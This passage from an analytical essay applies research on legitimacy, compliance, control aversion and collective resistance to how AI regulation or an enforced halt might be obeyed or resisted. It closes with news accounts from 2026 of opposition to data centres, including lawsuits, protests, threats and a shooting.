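The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep have argued since 2017 that correlations like these cannot support the policies people draw from them. Their update, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, still found no good evidence that policies which make the police treat people more fairly also make people more law-abiding. The correlations could have several other explanations. People who break the law tend to meet the police in unpleasant circumstances, and may therefore think badly of them. Questionnaires about whether people ought to obey the police may also partly measure a general hostility to authority, which could lead to both low scores and more offences. After three decades of research, *The limits of procedural justice* reaches much the same conclusion. It accepts the link between fair procedure and perceived legitimacy but finds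 little evidence that deliberate efforts to make policing fairer will substantially improve cooperation.

Following the same people over time helps with part of this problem. In the studies in the 2019 meta-analysis that did so, legitimacy still predicted compliance, but perceived fair treatment no longer had a separate effect. However, there were few such studies, and there were signs that unfavourable results had gone unpublished. An earlier review of police programmes designed to improve legitimacy found that they increased compliance and cooperation without increasing belief in the legitimacy of the police. If so, people may have responded to better treatment for reasons other than a stronger belief in police legitimacy.

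Others have tried to answer Nagin and Telep's objection with randomised trials. Posch, in a doctoral thesis on fair policing, combined a Scottish trial with several online experiments in the United States and Britain, and concluded that fair treatment during an encounter with the police helps cause people to see them as legitimate. *On the dual motivational force of legitimate authority* used data from a randomised trial to show that believing one has a duty to obey and believing the institution is morally appropriate both predict compliance. This second result is still partly a correlation, because randomising how officers behave does not randomise what citizens believe. The objection is now somewhat weaker for the step from treatment to belief, but it remains strong for the step from belief to behaviour, on which the argument about AI depends.

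Across five experiments, Alam and Rai's *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* found that people who morally approved of an act saw whoever punished it as less legitimate and became less willing to obey the law in general. Moral approval had a stronger effect than changes in the fairness of the procedure. The experiments measured stated willingness to obey, which is easier to shift than conduct. Still, if most AI researchers admire a colleague who publishes a powerful model for anyone to use, a regulator that punishes the colleague might lose legitimacy in their eyes, even if the hearing is fair.

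### Experiments on how an authority gets its power

Legitimacy is hard to study in the laboratory because whatever changes people's inner motives for complying tends to change their outside incentives too (Dickson, Gordon and Huber 2022, *Identifying legitimacy*). For instance, voters may choose a stricter enforcer and then comply because they expect stricter enforcement. In terms of the rule, an election might raise p as well as L.

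The political scientist Guy Grossman designed an experiment in rural Uganda to separate the two (Grossman 2011, *Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations*). He recruited 1,543 members of 50 farmers' associations to play public goods games in groups of about ten. In each of six rounds, each player received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and privately decided how many to give to the group. The experimenters doubled the contributions and divided them equally among the group, so in a group of ten a player got back a fifth of each coin they gave.

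Grossman assigned players at random to one of three versions. Some groups played all six rounds with no punishment. In the others, one player became a monitor after two rounds and could spend a coin of their own to take three coins from a player whose contribution seemed too low. Some of these groups chose the monitor by lottery, and the rest by secret ballot. Monitors kept the job until the end and gained nothing when contributions rose, so they had no incentive to seek re-election or to punish for profit.

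Groups with a monitor chosen by lottery gave 15.0% more than groups without one. Groups with an elected monitor gave 25.4% more than groups without one, which is about 9% more than the lottery groups gave. This difference appeared in the first round with a monitor, before anyone had seen the monitor punish. After losing coins to a monitor chosen by lottery, players raised their next contribution by about 0.57 coins on average, while those who lost coins to an elected monitor raised theirs by almost a whole coin.

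There is little evidence that elected monitors were better at the job. They were more often men, and wealthier and better educated, but those characteristics did not predict what players contributed. Nor did elected monitors punish significantly more often when they faced similar contributions. They did seem slightly less tolerant of low contributions in some rounds, so Grossman could not rule out every difference in enforcement. Baldassarri and Grossman (2011) presented the experiment in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* as evidence that both enforcement and legitimate authority increase cooperation.

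The result also partly supports the sceptic, because about three-fifths of the improvement came from having a monitor at all, even one nobody had chosen. A lottery among neighbours is a fair procedure that few people would resent, so Grossman compared two fairly acceptable authorities. The 9% gap is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if an outsider seized the right to punish. The gap might be much larger in that case, or fear might matter more and legitimacy less.

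Other experiments support this. Grossman cites work by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, who found that a policy raised cooperation more when participants chose it democratically than when experimenters imposed it. *Endogenous Institutions* (2023) studied groups whose members had few links to one another. Contributions were 8.6% higher when these groups elected a well-connected member to monitor the others than under an otherwise similar arrangement they had not chosen. When they voted to have no monitor, the gain from choosing was 22%. This suggests that people value making the decision themselves, even when they decide against supervision. In *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016), players could hand their power to punish to someone else. Groups in which everyone punished everyone else failed to stop free riding, but groups that voluntarily transferred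 the power to willing punishers sustained cooperation.

#### When imposed rules work better

Letting people vote on their institutions does not help every group cooperate. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted people into cooperative and uncooperative groups based on how they played a public goods game. Each group then played again under an institution with rules, monitoring, rewards and punishments. When the rules were fixed and the punishments high, both types of group mostly obeyed and contributed a lot. When players could vote to change the institution, the uncooperative groups did not reach high levels of cooperation.

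This is the best laboratory evidence for imposing a transition. If the states or companies that an AI agreement most needs to bind are the least inclined to cooperate, consulting them may produce weak rules. But the experimenters who imposed the institution had an advantage that no steering actor has, because the players had agreed to take part and had no reason to suspect them of wanting anything for themselves.

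#### What the enforcer stands to gain

*Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015) tested how an authority's pay and transparency affect people's willingness to support it. One player acted as an authority who could single out another for punishment, and the remaining players could then help or hinder the authority. This measured legitimacy by what people did, which avoids the weaknesses of a questionnaire. When players could see how the authority made its decisions, they gave more support to one on a fixed salary than to one that profited from the penalties. Less transparency reduced support for every kind of authority.

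In an experiment in Liberia described in the review *Punishment*, punishment by leaders increased cooperation only if the leaders received a flat fee, not if they earned more by punishing. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when outsiders were paid for punishing, the people they punished went on to give less to others. Their explanation is that payment obscures the message of a punishment, because the target can attribute the punishment to greed.

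A leading AI company that helped enforce a limit on training would benefit commercially whenever a competitor broke the limit and had to stop. A state with the most advanced models would be in a similar position. Even if either enforced the limit fairly, it might get less compliance than a body with nothing to gain. A coalition whose limits bind its own members has less of this problem, provided that outsiders can check that its members comply.

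### Control aversion

Under the rule L + pF ≥ c, more enforcement is sure to increase compliance only if it does not reduce L. Some people cooperate less because somebody is monitoring or forcing them, a reaction known as control aversion. Schmelz traces the term to a 2006 paper by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, *The Hidden Costs of Control*. In their experiment, people chose how much money to transfer to another person, either with complete freedom or under a requirement to transfer something.

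Schmelz tested for the same reaction in a real emergency. Between 29 April and 8 May 2020, during Germany's first COVID-19 lockdown, 4,799 people there answered an online survey about five measures: a contact-tracing app, vaccination, limits on contact, limits on travel, and masks. They rated from 0 to 4 how far they agreed to follow each measure if the government strongly recommended it but left it voluntary, and if the government enforced it.

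Average agreement was never substantially higher under enforcement. Between 25% of respondents (for travel limits) and 40% (for the app) agreed less when the measure was compulsory, while between 12% (for the app) and 28% (for masks) agreed more. Roughly half gave the same answer either way. Those who agreed less clearly outnumbered those who agreed more for the app, vaccination and contact limits, but the two groups were roughly equal for travel limits and masks. The contrast was sharpest for the app. If it was voluntary, 36% fully agreed to use it and 22% were totally opposed; if it was compulsory, 18% fully agreed and 41% were totally opposed. The voluntary figure was a good forecast of uptake. Within six weeks of the app's launch, downloads equaled about 37% of the phones that could run it.

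People who distrusted the government were more averse to control on all five measures. More surprisingly, the same was true of people who thought most others could be trusted, perhaps because they saw no need for force and felt insulted by it. Respondents who had lived under the East German regime were less averse, and the difference was larger among older people. If exposure to coercion made them less averse, control aversion would be a product of political history, and an actor steering an AI transition might meet more of it in liberal democracies than in states used to tight control.

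#### Mandates can still work

Schmelz deliberately asked whether people agreed with a rule rather than whether they would obey it. She notes other survey evidence that the vast majority of Germans said they would comply with a compulsory mask policy. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* also distinguishes agreement from compliance, since people may object to a vaccine mandate but get vaccinated because the law requires it.

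The rule can accommodate both effects. At the starting point, L and pF are both 20 and compliance is 40%. Doubling the number of inspectors raises the expected penalty to 40. If the inspections annoy people enough to cut L from 20 to 5, compliance still rises to 45%, but by much less than if L had stayed at 20. Compliance falls below 40% only if L falls below 0. At an L of −5, for example, it is 35%. Control aversion therefore makes enforcement less effective, but enforcement lowers compliance only when the aversion is strong.

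Schmelz argued for enforcing mask-wearing, travel limits and, to a degree, contact limits, because other people can see whether someone follows these rules and because voluntary cooperation tends to decay when it is needed repeatedly. She argued against enforcing the app, because people could leave their phones at home, and against compulsory vaccination, because two-thirds of respondents were willing to get vaccinated anyway.

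A government that wins obedience on AI through an unpopular mandate might lose some obedience on other matters. Schmelz warned that people who comply against their will may be left angry and hostile towards the government. *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* argues that enforcing a policy signals to citizens that their relationship with the government is hierarchical, and that such signals can alter the beliefs on which tax compliance and the rule of law depend. None of these surveys measured how large the loss of obedience would be.

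### What an AI regime would need from people

Any serious regime for AI, whether a national licensing law or an international halt, would need companies to register their chips, admit auditors and report honestly on what their systems do. It would also need employees to raise the alarm when a company does not. The authority's chance of noticing a violation differs greatly between these duties, and so does the importance of legitimacy. With costs spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a penalty of 200, as before, compliance would be as follows.

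| Chance of detection (p) | Compliance if L is 20 | Compliance if L is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 22% | 2% |

If the authority detects half of all violations, it can secure compliance without legitimacy. If it detects one in a hundred, nearly everyone who complies does so out of duty. It could raise the fine to compensate, but replacing a felt duty of 20 would take an increase of 2,000, to eleven times the original fine, and few individuals could pay that. Automated monitoring might instead raise the detection rate, and so reduce the authority's need for legitimacy.

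Penalties can enforce chip registration more easily than any other duty. The clusters that train the largest models are hard to hide because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity, and manufacturers keep records of what they sell. The owners also have assets to lose. Enforcement would be much weaker for small numbers of chips that people already own or buy second-hand. Whether that matters depends on how much a developer can do with a few scattered chips, which may well increase as algorithms improve.

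Penalties can get a laboratory to admit an auditor, since anyone can see a refusal, but they cannot easily make the visit useful. An auditor who doesn't know which experiments the laboratory has run will learn little from engineers who answer each question literally and volunteer nothing. The contact-tracing app had a similar problem, since the authorities could have checked that a phone had it installed, but not that its owner was carrying the phone.

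Honest reporting depends even more on goodwill. When a model behaves dangerously in an internal test, the company may be the only party that knows. A regulator that punishes the behaviour itself discourages honest reporting, because in the rule a harsh penalty for incidents increases c for a company that reports one, while the penalty for concealment applies only if somebody finds out. A regulator could reduce this problem by promising leniency to companies that report promptly. But companies would have to trust the regulator to keep its promise, and quasi-voluntary compliance depends on the same trust.

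Staff who raise alarms are the hardest case. A regulator cannot punish someone for staying silent about a danger if nobody else knows that the person noticed it, so the expected penalty for silence is close to zero. An engineer who speaks up, however, can lose their career and friends. Paying informants would offset some of that loss, but it might also make their accusations look motivated by money if the results on paid punishers carry over to informants, which these experiments did not test.

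Employees judge the legitimacy of their employer as well as that of the regulator. An engineer who thinks the company has no right to impose very powerful AI on the world has a motive to report it, while one who thinks the regulator is a front for a foreign government or a competitor has a motive to keep quiet. A company racing ahead without public consent may therefore be easier to police than one its staff admire. *The People versus Behavioral Science* notes that a general sense of duty to obey the law can sustain compliance with rules whose substance people reject. That sense of duty helps an established government but hardly helps a new international body.

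Silence by staff also lowers p for everything else, since the authority will often learn of unregistered chips or a falsified report only from an insider. Suppose ten people know about a violation and each decides independently whether to report it. If 22% of such people would do so, as in the last row of the table, the chance that at least one does is about 92%. If felt duty disappears and the figure drops to 2%, the chance falls to about 18%. With a hundred insiders, though, even 2% each gives a chance of about 87%. A regime with little legitimacy among researchers could therefore still expect to hear about a violation at a large laboratory, but would be much more likely to miss one by a small team.

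## Why most discontent never becomes organised resistance

An engineer can keep quiet about a violation alone, but a strike, boycott or uprising needs many people to act at about the same time, and most of them want to know what the others will do before they commit. A population can therefore reject a ruler's right to rule and still do almost nothing about it. The argument against imposing a transition includes the claim that some people will resist actively, which evidence of widespread discontent does not establish.

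### Thresholds

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled the problem as a choice each person makes between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, because the police are less likely to catch any particular rioter. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join first. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while someone with a threshold of 90 will join only after 90 others have.

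In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but nobody would join the first rioter. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one demented troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

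The model has a general form. Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) the share who have joined by time t. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when it reaches a size r at which F(r) = r, because everyone that a riot of that size could persuade has already joined.

Evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation (how widely thresholds vary) is below about 12.2, the riot never grows beyond about six people. Just above that value, nearly everyone joins, even though the crowd is no angrier on average.

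Chance also affects who turns up. Suppose that a city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start a riot. Another 14% will contain one such person but nobody willing to go second. Just over half of the gatherings would produce one rioter or none, while a neighbouring city with the same population might have a large riot.

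People also pay more attention to friends than to strangers. Suppose someone will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 out of 100 have joined. This person has 20 friends there, 15 of whom have joined, and counts each friend twice. The count becomes 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. Staff at an AI laboratory mostly know one another, so refusals by a few respected colleagues could matter more there than the same number scattered across an industry.

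### Hidden opposition

Granovetter's rioters can see what the people around them are doing, but not what those people privately want. The economist Timur Kuran used the term preference falsification for when people misrepresent their wishes in public because of how others might react. In his account, each person's willingness to oppose a government openly depends on how much open opposition there already is. Each opponent who hides their opinion makes the opposition look smaller, which gives others a reason to hide theirs.

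A government in this position can look secure to everyone, including its police and the dissidents. A minor event then makes a few people slightly braver, their example moves others, and the government falls. Participants are as surprised as anyone, since they didn't know how close their neighbours were to joining. Afterwards the revolt looks inevitable, partly because people who had supported the old government now have a reason to say they always hated it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) lists preference falsification among the explanations scholars have proposed for why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse came as surprises.

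Rulers can encourage people to feign support. Isegoria's blog post *A Simple Model of Cults of Personality*, which reproduces a model by the political scientist Xavier Marquez, points out that when everybody praises a dictator, nobody can tell how much of the praise is sincere. Anyone who sounds out a neighbour risks being denounced, because the neighbour may want to prove their own loyalty.

The weakness of Kuran's theory is that people may be quiet because they are content, not because they are hiding their anger. An analyst who assumes that silence hides anger can explain every revolution after it happens without being able to predict one. *Formal Models of Authoritarian Regimes* (2022) criticises models of autocracy for ignoring how rulers provide things people value, and adds that support for any regime is hard to assess.

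Preference falsification probably affects the politics of AI less in democracies than in countries that punish dissent. Most Americans tell pollsters that nobody should build superintelligence yet. Company staff are more likely to hide their doubts, because they have careers and shares to lose. For the general public, the main unknown is people's thresholds for protest, because polls record whether someone disapproves but not how many others would have to march before that person joined them.

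### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Discontented people also have to resist the same thing. Barry Weingast's 1997 article *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* models a ruler who faces two groups of citizens and can stay in power unless both resist.

In a hypothetical example, a ruler governs two groups, A and B. A group loses 3 if the ruler violates its rights and 1 if it resists, and resistance prevents the violation only if both groups take part. If the ruler targets only A's rights, B would lose 1 by resisting and gain nothing, so B stays out and A, expecting this, gives in. If the ruler targets the rights of both, each group loses 1 if both resist, 3 if it gives in, and 4 if it resists alone. Each group should then resist if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will. A group that puts the chance at 40% would therefore resist,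 while an equally discontented group that puts it at 30% would give in.

A ruler does best by wronging one group at a time. Weingast thought citizens could prevent this if each group defended the other, expecting similar help later. But they can do so only if they agree on what counts as a violation, and people with different interests and moral views usually don't. A constitution or a negotiated pact can give them a standard that everybody recognises.

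Opponents of AI currently have no such line. Some object to job losses, others to data centres near their homes, the use of artists' work, or the danger of extinction. A company can make concessions to one of these groups and carry on. A treaty like the one MIRI's staff propose would draw a much clearer line by setting a numerical limit on training and requiring enforcers to stop using force once the prohibited work has stopped. This would help enforcers identify violations and give everybody else a common standard for judging the enforcers. If they kept attacking a country after it had shut its project down, other countries would not need to debate whether this was a violation.

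Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, built this kind of expectation into his 2021 definition of legitimacy. In the passage quoted by the blog Roughly Daily, he called legitimacy "a pattern of higher-order acceptance", in which people accept an outcome and help bring it about because each expects everyone else to do the same. This differs from perceived legitimacy, because under Buterin's definition a ruler whom every citizen privately regards as a usurper would still be legitimate if each expected the others to obey.

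Acceptance of this kind can collapse quickly when expectations change. One of Buterin's examples is the blockchain Steem. In 2020 an investor bought the company behind it and won a struggle for control under the system's own voting rules. Many users then copied the system without the investor's holdings and moved to the copy. Software is easy to copy, but opponents of an AI company cannot copy its data centres, so they would find it much harder to leave together.

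#### What makes disapproval common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ten thousand people who each read a leaflet at home learn as much about their ruler as they would if they heard it read aloud in a square, but in the square they also learn that the others have heard it. This is why governments that tolerate a lot of private grumbling still ban meetings.

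Public events best help discontented people organise when they show both that the ruler has crossed a line and that other people mind. An election that the ruler loses and then ignores shows both, because the count reveals how many people oppose the ruler. A large demonstration that the police fail to disperse shows that opposition is common and that joining it is fairly safe. For AI, comparable events might include a court ruling that a company broke the law, a deadly accident that investigators trace to a named system, or the public resignation of senior staff. A steering actor that moves in many small steps, none clearly worse than the last, avoids creating such an event.

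### Regimes without an alternative

Even people who know that they all want a ruler gone may have nobody to put in the ruler's place. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that a regime's stability depends much less on its legitimacy than on whether people have a preferable alternative. People can despise a government and go along with it because they see no other option. His *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy* concluded that a loss of legitimacy is not enough to break an authoritarian regime, and that liberalisation requires an open split within the ruling bloc. His later book *Democracy and the Market* (1991) argued that the threat to such a regime is an organised project for a different future.

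His explanation of the split resembles Granovetter's model of a riot, but with powerful people instead of a crowd. Suppose a move towards reform succeeds if enough members of the ruling bloc join it. A member who joins when too few others do can expect to suffer for it, and one who holds back when enough others join ends up on the losing side. Members can therefore reverse their behaviour when their expectations of the others change, even if their interests stay the same.

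Przeworski therefore reinterpreted several supposed causes of regime breakdown as signals that a conflict is coming. They include the approaching death of the regime's founder with no settled succession, an economic crisis, foreign pressure, and a loss of legitimacy shown by mass unrest or non-compliance. Each makes it more dangerous for members of the ruling bloc to miss the chance to join a reform. When the bloc stays united, popular unrest becomes a contest of physical force, which the government usually wins.

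Rulers often behave as though they agree with him. In 1965 Poland's government let villagers replace official candidates for the lowest tier of rural councils. Przeworski helped analyse the results and found that the replacements had almost the same party affiliations as the official candidates. Even so, the party leadership could not tolerate the uncertainty. It had at times put up with spontaneous protests, which, unlike elections, do not create a regular procedure for removing officials.

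The best reply to Przeworski uses his own list of signals. If a visible loss of legitimacy can split the ruling bloc, it can indirectly help to bring a regime down. Rulers are also partly responsible for the lack of an alternative, because they spend resources suppressing the unions, parties and churches that might organise one. A ruler whom people accept can avoid much of that spending. Finally, about a decade after Przeworski wrote that most dictatorships had fallen only on the battlefield, several communist governments in Eastern Europe gave way with little fighting.

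His argument applies unevenly to AI. People who want to stop a data centre don't need an alternative government, because even a delay is a success for them. People living under a state or company with a decisive lead in AI would have far more trouble finding an alternative, particularly if nobody else could build systems to match it. Rival governments are already organised, with budgets, armies and procedures for making decisions. A government that thinks a transition illegitimate can speed up its own programme without waiting to see whether others will act, although it would face the coordination problem if it wanted several countries to act together.

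### Is legitimacy irrelevant?

Marquez (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, goes further than Przeworski. He argues that appeals to legitimacy conceal very different, often inconsistent, accounts of how rulers obtain obedience, and that social scientists would do better to drop the concept and describe the mechanisms. His argument has force because, besides the motives Weber listed, the expectation that others will obey and the lack of an alternative can each keep people quiet, whatever they think of the ruler.

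Gerschewski's *Legitimacy in Autocracies* defends the concept of legitimacy by separating belief from behaviour. It classifies people by how they act and by whether they favour the regime, oppose it or don't care. True believers and opportunists both act in the regime's favour, but opportunists oppose it and comply out of fear or calculation. His example is Syria under Hafiz al-Asad, where people acted as if they revered the leader. An observer who counted only acts of obedience would group the two types together and badly misjudge what happens when the threat of punishment weakens.

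Autocrats also seem to think that belief matters. El-Menshawy's *Why autocrats' strategies of legitimation are worth studying* notes that they devote substantial time, resources and personnel to gaining acceptance. But *Legitimating Identities* points out that a ruler's "need" for legitimation is only a hypothesis to explain why rulers so regularly engage in it. Marquez's model of personality cults offers a rival explanation, that propaganda can prevent opponents from finding one another even if nobody believes it.

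Grossman's experiment in Uganda is better evidence that belief matters. Elected monitors won somewhat more cooperation than monitors with the same powers who were chosen by lottery. Marquez still has a good point about loose explanations. "They rebelled because the regime was illegitimate" explains very little unless we know whether people stopped feeling a duty to obey, stopped expecting others to obey, or stopped being afraid.

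### Resistance that needs no organisation

Much resistance avoids the coordination problem. The American political scientist James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village in the late 1970s, and in *Weapons of the Weak* (1985) he described what he called everyday forms of resistance, such as foot-dragging, evasion, false compliance, feigned ignorance, gossip and petty theft. Because these acts need no leader or plan, and a careful person can deny them, the threshold for taking part (how many others must act first) is close to 0.

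Scott's village was also going through an imposed technological change, as combine harvesters took away much of the harvest work that poorer families depended on. The women who transplanted the rice tried an undeclared boycott of farmers who hired the machines, but it failed when the farmers turned to outside labour, and the machines stayed. Quiet evasion worked better against the official Islamic tithe, which farmers in the region underpaid without organising or rioting.

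The tithe depended on thousands of farmers reporting their harvests honestly, while a harvester needed only an owner and a driver. An enforced halt to AI resembles the tithe, because companies, local officials and researchers could each weaken it by doing slightly less than the rules required. A company racing ahead is closer to the harvester, because it needs little cooperation from the public, although it still depends on its own staff.

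Everyday resistance is weak evidence about legitimacy. Farmers have a reason to underpay a tax whatever they think of the authority that collects it, and an engineer who skips a tedious safety report may just be busy. Scott relied on what villagers said in private to interpret their actions, and a regulator looking at incomplete forms will seldom have that kind of information.

### Jumps, polls and violations

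If open resistance depends on thresholds and on expectations about other people, it should come in jumps. Years of disapproval might produce a few small protests, then a very large one after an event that changes what people expect of each other. Opinion polls would be a poor guide to this, because two populations with the same average opinion can behave very differently. In an extreme case from Macy and Evtushenko, 100 people would each join as soon as one other person had started, but nobody acts because nobody will go first. Everyone in Granovetter's crowd ends up rioting, though its members are much less eager on average.

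But Macy and Evtushenko also found that average opinion matters more than Granovetter's model implies. In his model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let people occasionally act against their thresholds, at an average error rate of about 3%. They ran simulations with an average threshold of 25 and the critical standard deviation of 12.2. Without errors, only about a quarter of the crowds of 100 reached nearly full participation. With errors, practically all of them did within 25 rounds, because eventually someone joined too early and bridged the gap. Groups of 1,000 reached it in 10 rounds. Groups of 10 stayed almost as unpredictable as without errors.

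In the simulation's large groups, the average strength of feeling was a fairly good guide to whether people eventually acted. The simulation assumes that everybody can see everybody else and that no government responds with arrests or concessions, and its rounds do not correspond to days or years. Even so, it undermines any confident claim that a clear public violation matters more than the general level of disapproval. A violation probably has more influence on when a large public mobilises, while the level of disapproval may have more influence on whether it does. A steering actor that avoids scandals while most people still oppose it is therefore probably not safe from a sudden revolt.

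Some of the groups that matter most in an AI transition are small. A laboratory's safety team may have a few dozen members, and only a handful of states could build very powerful AI soon. In groups this size, one person willing to go first can change the outcome, so an observer learns little from an average. A survey could ask people how many colleagues would have to refuse an order before they would refuse it too. But Kuran's objection would apply to the answers, since the staff with the most to lose by refusing also have the most to lose by admitting that they might.

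## Obstruction, sabotage and attacks directed at AI so far

Americans have become more uneasy about AI, but very few have taken drastic action against it. The Miami Herald's *Data Center Backlash Turns to Threats and Violence as Anger Spreads* (2026) cites several polls. Half of adults told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021. More than 70% told The Economist and YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. In May 2026 a majority told Gallup that they opposed having a data centre, which houses computers that run AI and other online services, in their area. Almost nine in ten people told CNN in September that they were more concerned than excited about the rising number of data centres, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

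People also have little trust in those who make decisions about AI. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that 17% of Americans in 2025 trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time, and that 31% trust it to regulate AI responsibly. In a survey published by the AI company Anthropic in June 2026, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. The Anthropic question comes closest to measuring perceived legitimacy because it is about who decides. But people may distrust a company's judgement and still accept its right to choose what it builds, as they do with car makers and film studios.

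About 130 million American adults, or half the total, are worried. CNN looked at police records from dozens of places and found about 70 cases of alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks over data centres in a year. Even if the true number were a hundred times higher, there would be only one case for every 19,000 or so worried adults. Some of the others may be waiting for someone else to go first, as in Granovetter's model of a riot. Many are probably more worried about other things, and those who want to stop a data centre can vote, sue or attend a planning meeting.

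### Lawsuits, votes and an occupation

Most people who act against AI use lawful or non-violent obstruction. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks opposition to data centres, found hundreds of local groups active in 42 states by the end of 2025. Data Center Watch also estimated that opponents blocked or delayed about $98 billion worth of projects between March and June 2025. This figure is not directly comparable with the $400 billion or more that the five largest technology companies spent on infrastructure in 2025, because a project's full value may cover years of spending and a delayed project may still go ahead.

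Developers can also respond to a refusal by building somewhere else. CBS News' *Data center developer tried to "razzle dazzle" while sharing few specifics* reports that Amazon's cloud computing business asked for property tax rebates of up to 90% for 30 years in Hood County, Texas. Dave Eagle, one of the county's five commissioners, said the company would not tell them exactly what it wanted to build, and he voted against the project. It is now going ahead in the next county, where Amazon got the rebate it wanted. Developers have proposed about 1,500 data centres in the United States, in addition to at least 3,000 existing ones, so one county's refusal probably affects where they build more than how many they build.

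Refusals by whole states would be harder to avoid. By June 2026, fourteen states were considering moratoriums on data centres, and several governors of both parties had paused incentives or proposed new limits. Florida's Republican governor signed a law that makes large data centres pay the full cost of their power. In Festus, Missouri, opponents of a data centre could legally punish the people responsible for it. After the town council approved the project, voters replaced every incumbent who was up for re-election.

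The protests have spread beyond the United States. In early November 2026, about a hundred protesters occupied the construction site of a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam. According to Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* (2026), a coalition called Stop Dirty Data Centres had planned actions at 85 places in Europe for 6 and 7 November. The coalition wants an immediate moratorium on large data centres until governments set clearer rules, but says it does not oppose progress or want to close existing sites. Its complaints cover energy bills, water, housing, surveillance, militarisation and big technology companies undermining democracy. Microsoft said it respected people's right to peaceful expression but did not condone unlawful action. The demand for clearer rules suggests that the coalition still accepts governments' right to make them.

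### Threats against officials and building sites

On 12 October 2026, CNN published a count of police calls linked to data centres. According to ynet, police in dozens of communities answered more than 100 such calls in a year. These included roughly 70 alleged threats, acts of intimidation or planned attacks, while dozens of other reports concerned street protests, confrontations with construction crews and officials' requests for extra patrols. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫 暴力恐嚇與官員死亡威脅頻傳*, a Chinese-language account of the same investigation, also describes more than 100 police reports covering dozens of threats. The count therefore does not show 100 threats, and it is not a national total because it includes only what people reported to the police forces whose records CNN examined.

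More than ten of the cases were bomb threats against construction sites. In April, workers fled an Amazon site in Manassas, Virginia, after someone left a note about bombs, but police found none. The same month, thousands of workers evacuated a site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, and a second threat followed a month later. Developers lose working days to such hoaxes and police spend hundreds of hours on them, while the person responsible runs little risk. Police have not found suspects for the bomb threats in Iowa, Maryland, Utah or Virginia.

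People who threaten officials online are easier to identify. In February, while the city of Troy, Illinois, was debating a large data centre, a 33-year-old businessman suggested on Facebook that people start shooting those involved. Police arrested him that day, and he faces charges of intimidation and harassment. He described himself as a moderate Republican, said others had taken his words out of context, and complained that the mayor and council did not really listen to the public.

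Some of the anger has fallen on people who had neither approved nor built a data centre. Scripps News' *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* describes Tyrone Township, Michigan, which had a moratorium in force and no data centre in development. After a video clip spread online of its leaders refusing to say whether they had signed non-disclosure agreements with developers, the township received abusive messages from all over the country, some calling for officials to be killed. The township supervisor later said they could have just answered the question, since they had signed no such agreements. In Cathedral City, California, the owner of a construction company received vicious calls at night from people who believed he was building a data centre, when his crew was working on a housing estate.

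The Tyrone episode supports the idea that secrecy provokes people more than a project does, because there was no project. Similarly, players in Dickson, Gordon and Huber's laboratory experiments gave less support to authorities whose decisions they could not see. But many of the people who wrote to Tyrone lived far away and knew about it only from a clip, so their messages are better evidence of how quickly strangers will assume corruption than of what residents will accept.

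Threats can make officials give up their posts. The board of Saline Township, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for a large data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle, but the dispute ended in a settlement and construction went ahead. Residents blamed the board despite its vote and began efforts to recall its members. The treasurer, Jennifer Zink, resigned in May 2026 because of death threats.

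### The attacks of April 2026

At about 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, somebody fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. Neither was hurt. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data centre, which he had publicly supported and many residents had opposed. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), police called the shooting a targeted attack and had reported no arrest by late October. It is therefore unknown whether the attacker lived in the district, or cared more about water, electricity or AI.

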